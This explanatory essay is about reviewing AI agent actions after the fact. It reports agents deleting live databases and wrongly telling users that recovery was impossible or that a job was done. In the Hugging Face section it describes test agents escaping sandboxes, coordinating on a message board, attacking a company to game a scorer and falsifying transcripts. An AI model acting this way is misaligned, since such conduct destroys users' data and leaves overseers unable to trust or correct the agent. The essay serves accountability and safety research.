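# After-the-fact review and explanation of AI actions: what they can account for and what they cannot undo

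## What does it mean to answer for something an AI system did?

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, moving money or sending messages. After-the-fact review is any examination of such an action that begins once it has taken effect, for example after data has gone or a payment has cleared. Companies review their own agents' mistakes, and courts and regulators sometimes review the companies. The aim is accountability, which roughly means that whoever acted has to explain the conduct to someone entitled to judge it and may face consequences. How much a review can still achieve depends on what people want from it and on who is there to answer.

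### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software kept separate from the live one. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to send commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add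 and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command, which required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent quoted its standing instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asks, then listed its failings: it had guessed, had not checked whether the volume was shared with the live system, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane called this a confession. It may not describe what actually caused the deletion, and Futurism pointed out that Crane's own account relies heavily on it.

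On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, with the three-month-old backup as a stopgap. The missing data was later restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes from when the two men made contact. Leib dates Crane's announcement to the Sunday, while Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to the Monday. Some coverage missed or garbled the recovery. As late as 4 May, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still described the old backup as the final remedy. The better evidence is that PocketOS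 got its records back after an outage of more than thirty hours and a good deal of emergency work.

Railway's fullest answer came from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, one of its engineers, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even if the customer has not set up its own. The agent had used an old route into Railway's system that carried out deletions immediately, whereas the web dashboard would have delayed the same request by 48 hours. The old route also made the backups look unavailable. Crane had complained that every Railway token has unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but granted that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the thirty-hour delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already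 handling the ticket.

Crane accused Cursor, the maker of the tool, of advertising guardrails that failed to stop destructive commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the recovery.

### Actor, forum, consequences

Many people commented on the deletion, but how many of them gave an account of it depends on what accountability means. Scholars of public administration often start from Mark Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, who was writing about the European Union, thought the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass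 judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist.

Railway's case fits Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well. Railway is an actor, and PocketOS, as a paying customer, is a forum. The conduct at issue is the design of the tokens and of the delete command. Bovens allows the obligation to be informal, and some of the pressure on Railway plainly was, since Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time ABC reported on it. Railway did explain itself. Crane could ask questions, although for more than a day nobody answered the one he cared about, whether Railway could recover the data. He also passed judgement, advising other customers to reconsider using the company, and he had contacted a lawyer. None of the coverage mentions a lawsuit or a penalty, but Bovens requires only that consequences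 be possible, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information.

PocketOS is also an actor. Its rental customers had trusted it with their records and had no dealings with Cursor or Railway. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists PocketOS as the agent's deployer. Some readers of Crane's post blamed him for giving the agent too much access. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

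The accountability relationship with Anysphere and Anthropic is weak. Crane had accusations and the press had questions, but neither could compel the companies to reply, as a court could.

The agent itself answered Crane's question in detail within the conversation and declared itself guilty. At first sight that was a better response than anybody else's, but nothing could happen to the agent as a result. It has no money for a court to take and no licence or job to lose. Anthropic could retrain or withdraw the model, which one might call a punishment, but Anthropic and its customers would bear the cost, and the aim would be a better product, as when a carmaker recalls a faulty brake. On Bovens's test, then, the confession is information. If true, it may be useful to whoever is reviewing the case, but it doesn't discharge anyone's obligation.

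### The company answers

Courts and legislatures have so far reached the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024, a man had booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that the airline's staff later told him it did not allow this, and that he claimed $880. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2024). The chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.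 According to Mondaq, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02.

California has since put a similar idea into law. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts, which says the rule took effect on 1 January 2026, connects it to a 1979 IBM remark that a computer cannot be held accountable, reasoning that if that is so, the people and organisations behind the computer have to be. The bill's supporters were concerned about more serious harms than lost bookings, and *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

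The California rule removes one excuse, but defendants can still contest causation or argue that the harm was not foreseeable. The rule also doesn't settle which company should pay. If a dispute like PocketOS's reached a Californian court, none of the three companies involved with the agent could say "the AI did it by itself", because PocketOS used the agent, Anysphere built it and Anthropic developed the model. Each could still argue that one of the others was the real cause. The rule doesn't seem to apply to Railway for this agent, because Railway neither built nor used it. Cooper's statement to ABC blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions.

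Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for what. One remedy he describes is to hold the whole organisation to account, so that the forum need not work out which official did what. That works well for Air Canada, which involved one company and one website, but less well when four companies contributed, since the forum must still choose among them. Crane named Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements in his own list of failures, and left the question of Anthropic's share for a later post.

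### Explaining and justifying

Bovens asks the actor to explain and justify an action, and reviewers of AI actions easily confuse the two. An explanation identifies what caused the action. A justification is an argument that the action was acceptable, and it can be sound even if it played no part in causing the action.

If the volume had held only disposable test data, someone could rightly have defended the deletion as harmless, even if the agent had never checked the contents. That defence would not explain why the agent acted. Conversely, "I guessed" may be a true explanation of the deletion without justifying it.

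Railway's position can be read as an explanation or as a justification. Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried valid authorisation and that Railway's system honoured it as it would any other. This is hard to fault as an explanation of why the deletion went through, but much weaker as a justification (the request was valid, so carrying it out was fine). Railway did not rely on that justification, since it changed the system the same week. Crane's "it found it" can also be read both ways. It correctly describes how the agent got the token, but whether it excuses PocketOS depends on whether a careful company would have left a token like that where an agent could read it. More detail about the agent's search would not settle that question.

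A forum can sometimes reach a judgment with very little explanation. The tribunal ruled against Air Canada because the airline had not taken enough care. It did not need to know why the chatbot had given a wrong answer, though an engineer trying to prevent the same error would.

### Four things people want from a review

The engineer and the tribunal want different things from a review, so it can satisfy one and fail the other. A review can have at least four aims.

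- **A true account** of what happened and why.
- **A judgement with consequences** for whoever was at fault.
- **Repair** of the damage.
- **Prevention** of the next case.

The account and the judgement concern something nobody can now change. Repair depends on what can still be restored. Prevention mostly helps other people, who may never have heard of the original case.

In the PocketOS case, the account, the judgement and the repair turned out differently. The account is good on mechanics, since Crane and Railway agree on the command, the token and the missing confirmation step. It is weaker on who knew what when. Crane's first post says that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but after the recovery Crane said that Cooper had stepped in fast "the moment he found out". Those two statements are hard to reconcile. There was no formal judgement. Repair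 went far better than anyone had expected on the Saturday, but getting the records back on Sunday or Monday didn't help a clerk who had already faced a queue of customers without them.

To prevent a repeat, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. This protects every Railway customer, but not people whose agents delete things elsewhere. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code tool deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

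The aims can also conflict. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to say less, so the threat of consequences may mean that less of the truth comes out. Some institutions reduce this conflict by doing without punishment. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose sanctions but are often very effective at getting redress for people.

### Who reviews, and when

Everything the public knows about the PocketOS deletion comes from interested parties. Crane was an angry customer who had to placate his own customers. Abdelwahab works for Railway, and the second half of his post promotes Railway's agent and other products, including one with which he writes that an agent cannot "go rogue". His post is an internal review that Railway chose to publish. In an outside investigation, somebody independent of the actor sets the questions and, ideally, can demand the records.

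Insiders do have a large advantage because they can see the system. On the Saturday, Crane believed in good faith that his recent backups no longer existed. He was wrong, but only Railway could have known that. An outsider without access to the records would probably have reached a confident but mistaken conclusion, and the people who could correct it had a reputation to protect.

None of the coverage mentions an independent investigator. The public catalogues are not a substitute, because their compilers work from press reports and cannot question anybody. The entry on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has an AI-generated summary that records "significant data loss" but omits the recovery.

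An AI system's action can be checked before execution (the moment it takes effect outside the system), during it, or after it. Requiring a person to approve a deletion is a check beforehand. Monitoring that can halt an agent partway through a job is a check during execution, though the nine seconds in this case left little time for one. Accountability mainly comes after execution. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes it as basically *ex post*, while allowing that a forum may monitor conduct as it happens and that actors may anticipate having to answer for what they do. Bovens agrees, and he separates accountability from control, the broader activity of directing what others do. Limiting the token to editing domain names would have been a form of control, and it would have stopped this deletion without anyone having to explain their actions.

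Under Railway's new rule, a deleted volume becomes unavailable immediately, but Railway keeps the data for 48 hours before erasing it. A customer who notices in time can review the deletion after the agent has carried it out but before the loss is final.

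## Which effects of an action can be reversed?

Railway's delay helps only because there is still something to give back. Many actions leave nothing, and then no review can repair the damage.

### Three classes of effect

An effect is reversible if someone can restore exactly what was there before, compensable if only money or a further act can offset it, and irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or fully offset the effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of an agent's tools in much this way. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class for changes that are hard to recover from, often because a person or an outside body has to help.

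If the system saves a snapshot (a copy) of a file before an agent edits it, loading the snapshot reverses the edit. A refund to the wrong customer is compensable because the company can pay the right customer and ask the wrong one to return the money. If that person refuses, the company at least knows how much it has lost. Sending an email is irreversible once the recipient has read it, because deleting the message doesn't make them forget what it said.

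Data leaks are irreversible too, though some do less lasting damage than others. A company can replace a leaked password, but not a patient's medical history. Death is the clearest example of an irreversible effect. A court may order a payment to the family, but the payment doesn't offset the loss.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if it was recorded in full, whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The last condition is why a backup cannot undo a disclosure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies the same idea in a practical rule that undo should be described by its consequences as well as by the command, since reverting a file on a laptop does not retract a release that has already gone out.

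Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and 31 exactly restorable. These draft labels are rather tentative. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class and six in a more recoverable one, so the draft was, if anything, too optimistic about recoverability.

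### The same action in different surroundings

Labeling a tool by whether its effects can be reversed is only partly useful, because reversibility depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. Deleting a customer database, for example, is reversible only if a recent copy exists somewhere the same command cannot reach. In *Remediation*, an essay on what happens after an AI agent goes wrong, Vanlightly stresses that someone has to set up the means of recovery beforehand.

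Whether closing a browser tab can be reversed can depend on the browser and the type of text box. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. In an editor that allows formatting, the text was lost in all three browsers. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy someone's work without having checked either detail.

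An effect can become harder to reverse as later work builds on it. In another of their experiments, an agent edited a file and then somebody else edited the same file. Restoring the original snapshot erased both edits in every trial. A more careful method compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

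### Rollback, compensation and limits

The simplest way to make an action reversible is to save a checkpoint. The system records the state of the files or database before the agent acts, and a person or an automatic test then inspects the result. If the result is bad, the system restores the checkpoint, which engineers call rollback. Databases offer a stricter form, the transaction, in which a group of changes stays provisional until a command commits or cancels them all.

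*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as a single transaction. Cordon makes the agent's changes in a shadow copy of the files and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which results fed into which later steps. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and draft a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the record shows that the message derives from something secret. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together, then either copies the changes into the real files and releases the messages, or discards both.

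The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds in five test scenarios. But the outbox only delays messages, and rollback cannot undo a message that has already been sent.

Commercial products have the same limit. The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that restores files, databases and code from snapshots. Its head of AI warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and anything outside the customer's systems are harder to undo.

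For work like that, engineers borrow an idea that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which takes effect at once, and paired the steps with compensating steps C1, C2 and so on, each of which offsets its partner. If the job fails after step Tj, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, and the full history reads:

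T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

An agent arranging a trip might reserve a car, charge a card and then find that no hotel has a room. It would refund the card and then release the car. The customer's statement still shows a charge and a refund, and the rental firm may have turned someone else away in the meantime. The saga, a series of steps that can each be compensated for, has ended in an acceptable state that differs slightly from the original.

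*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that compensate for AI agents' actions. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps while it builds the plan. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, which a separate undo agent uses to revert them. Either way, the compensation has to be correct, and a model may have written it. *POLAR* raises this concern, as does *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), in which researchers changed an agent's instructions and then tried to change them back. A saved copy restored the agent's earlier behaviour, but an undo that a model wrote without seeing the old instructions did not.

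When an action can be neither rolled back nor compensated for, an operator can still cap how much the agent can affect. The cap doesn't reverse mistakes, but it limits how much damage they can do before a reviewer finds them. If a customer service agent may refund at most $50 at a time, up to 20 times a day, and somebody reviews the refunds every evening, one day's mistakes can't cost more than $1,000.

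### The argument for checking results

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases a general defence of after-the-fact review on these tools. People who supervise agents often approve code or commands before they run. But code is hard to understand, and someone who approves a command without understanding it has checked little. Patil and colleagues argue that it is often much easier to look at what the command did. They compare this to baking, where it is probably better to taste the cake than to check the recipe.

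The argument depends on a second premise, stated explicitly, that the user must be able to undo a mistake or the possible damage must be small enough to tolerate. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but still refuse to give it access to a bank account.

GoEX is also working software that offers two kinds of undo. With versioning, it holds a database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This guarantees a return to the earlier state but slows the system down. With reversal, GoEX has a language model write the opposite command, which lets other users carry on working but isn't guaranteed to succeed. For databases and files, GoEX first tests the action and its opposite on a copy or a miniature version. For web services, it keeps a table of which reversals have worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once.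 That rule is reasonable for Slack messages, but when an action deletes a company's records, one failed reversal may be enough to lose them permanently.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's actions may come late, after other things have come to depend on them. They also concede that, for an audit report, it might be better to check the process than the result. The same seems true of a decision to refuse someone a benefit, since a refusal letter can look proper whether or not the reasoning behind it was lawful.

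Patil and colleagues also offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of checking, so their case rests on plausibility. It is convincing for a spreadsheet or a draft web page, where anyone can look at the result and a copy is available. It doesn't support checking emails after they have been sent, and Patil and colleagues don't claim that it does. For email, they propose letting the agent read messages but not send them.

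### How often recovery works

Even when a system offers undo, it may not work when people need it. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public reports of recovery in 50 agent systems, including research prototypes and products that run coding agents on people's machines. Of 128 reports from real use, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, with the rest unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the work in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback did so in 1 of 15.

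Some of the failures occurred even though the undo worked as designed. One user of Aider, a coding tool, ran the undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and people seldom file a complaint to say that undo worked. AI models also assigned the initial labels to the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The study's findings about what products offer are firmer evidence. None of the 38 products could compensate for an agent's effects on an outside system. Only research prototypes attempted that, and Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using their recovery guarantees in real operation.

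Sah and colleagues ran controlled tests of what happens when an outside system carries out an agent's request but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. For example, an agent renewing a $1,200 subscription sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed roughly four in five jobs when nothing went wrong. When the fault occurred and simple retrying was the only recovery method, they recovered in about 21 per cent of the cases they could otherwise handle.

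The moment of the fault made a large difference, as a further test of the same two models on four multi-step jobs showed.

| When the fault struck | Recovered by simply retrying | Recovered by checking the outside system first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking helped partway through in only one of the four jobs. In another, a leftover lock file blocked the repair. The biggest improvement came from making the outside systems recognise and ignore repeated requests, which raised recovery after a lost confirmation to 97 per cent across all 12 jobs. UndoBench tests recovery from faults rather than the reversal of bad decisions, and it did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

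Agents also seldom try to go back. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents had completed on a computer desktop, pushed the agents off course partway through, and tested whether they returned to the earlier state. They checked each return by replaying the remaining steps to see whether the task still came out right. The best openly available model they tested succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average. Explicit instructions to restore the earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points across the models tested. So the agents had some ability to go back, but rarely used it while working on a task.

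Database engineers have long set targets for how quickly a system must recover and how much recent data it may lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that research on agent memory had not yet adopted such targets.

### Detecting and responding in time

Even a reliable undo has to arrive before the effect becomes final. Let D be the time from execution until somebody notices the problem, R the further time until their response works, and F the time from execution until the effect is final. Review can stop the effect only if

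D + R < F

Under Railway's rule, F is 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, and a customer who first looks on Monday morning is too late. When an action is immediately irreversible, F is zero and no reviewer can act in time to undo it. In a long run of actions, each has its own deadline, so a reviewer who steps in halfway cannot undo the early ones but can still prevent the rest.

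Knight Capital's trading failure of 1 August 2012 had all of these features. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was conventional software, not AI, but it acted very fast and without supervision. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

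In the preceding days, a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight routing servers and missed the last. That server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg. So when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled.

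In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. By the end it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who acted on the first email would have had 89 minutes to check the problem before the market opened and the trades were executed.

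Senior staff noticed the problem fairly quickly, because they saw a large position building up in one account when trading opened. Their monitor tracked positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The response was slower, because Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers hunted for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

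By then most of the trades were final. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only at prices 30 per cent or more away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists the cut-offs. The exchange cancelled trades in the stock KWK at $5.91 or above, so a purchase at $5.90 stood.

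That may look arbitrary, but the other party to each trade might already have relied on it. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, said in a statement included in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clearly defined rules on which trades to break had given the market certainty.

Knight could offset the trades that were not cancelled only by closing the positions, which cost it more than $460 million. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that shareholders lost 70 per cent of their equity in the firm.

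An automatic limit might have stopped the orders when the reviewers could not. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million ceiling, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at the ceiling would probably have triggered within seconds.

### When an agent misreports what is reversible

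The people at Knight had no reason to think the trades would cancel themselves. But a person who asks an AI agent whether an action can be reversed may get a wrong answer.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from a user's instructions. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent reported deleting records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but according to Vanlightly, he tried one anyway and got his data back.

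Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, agreed, telling IT Brew that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said otherwise. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding records he could have restored. Worse, he might have let the checkpoints expire, if Replit kept them only for a limited time. When a person is falsely told that nothing can be done, R in the timing condition lasts as long as they believe it.

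An agent can also make the opposite mistake and report success after destroying data, which delays detection of the loss. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its next commands destroyed the files one by one. It then saw that the original folder was empty and reported that this stage of the job was complete. When the user asked it to put the files back, it could not find them.

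Replit's remedy was to have its agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. That should help if the documentation is right. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. It worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files without restoring Git's record of the unfinished merge.

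## What can investigators find out afterwards?

Investigators can establish what happened even when nobody can restore what an agent destroyed. The agent's own report is a poor basis for this, as the Replit and Gemini CLI cases showed. Investigators need records made while the agent was acting, and enough knowledge of the system to interpret them.

### The evidence an investigation needs

The most obvious evidence is a log of what the agent received and did, ideally with the time of each step. The most useful log is a transcript, which records the agent's inputs, actions and results. A full transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

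Investigators also need documentation of which model was running, how its developer trained it, what instructions it had and which safeguards were on. If they can run the model themselves, they can test their explanations. Finally, they need to know what each of the agent's tools could do and with what permissions.

In the PocketOS case, a log of the deletion would show a single valid command. An investigator would need the agent's standing instructions to see that the agent had broken a rule, and Railway's documentation to see that the web dashboard would have delayed the same request. Companies hold nearly all of this kind of material, and public catalogues of AI incidents seldom include an agent's chain of thought.

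*Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for holding anyone to account for what an agent did:

- Action recoverability: reviewers can reconstruct the agent's actions from the records. The term refers to recovering the record of an action, not to undoing the action.
- Lifecycle coverage: the records cover the whole life of the system, including what happened before and after the action in question.
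- Policy checkability: reviewers can compare the actions with the rules that applied.
- Responsibility attribution: reviewers can trace an action to whoever was responsible for it.
- Evidence integrity: reviewers have good reason to think that nobody has altered the records.

A case can meet some of these conditions but not others. The PocketOS deletion meets the condition of action recoverability, but responsibility for it is still unsettled.

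### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest public investigation of AI agents so far concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no access to the open internet or to one another.

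The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the start of Hugging Face's reconstruction, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a message board |
| 9 | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins, at 02:28 UTC |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
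| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff worked out what the attackers had done by using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own computers. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not say whose agents had carried it out or which model powered them.

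OpenAI found the source of the attack partly by accident. While following up the alert of 19 July, its staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them, according to a timeline Willison compiled from an OpenAI presentation. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI anyway, since its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

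Nine days had passed since the agents first broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face had shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, so OpenAI's review came too late to help stop the attack. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and a review could not undo that disclosure.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

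The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
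2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 more, but they didn't get the full contents of the message board until late on the second day. Their first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

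During a second visit, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was. They took random messages from the board and searched the evidence for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for traces of the message board and supplied the transcripts it found, about 1,200 in all, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators' AI tools traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, linked six more to a likely author and failed to place one. After allowing for gaps within transcripts, Wijk and colleagues estimated that they now had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

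The extra evidence changed the investigators' findings. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They did not learn until the third visit that the agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and they could not rule out having missed subtler cases. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the public would have had a much weaker account.

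### What the agents did, and why

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a request for help on a server that all the agents used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. On 11 July, after one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other projects to take part. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined.

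Hugging Face inferred from what it could see that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That was reasonable, since the agents were searching for datasets connected with the test.

The transcripts pointed to a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

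The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was using its own version, which did not check how an agent had reached its answer. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each agent. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' earlier attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's theory therefore seems to have been partly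 right.

Hugging Face could not have settled the question with its own records, because they showed actions but not the reasoning behind them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a general case for looking further, because a harmful action doesn't prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

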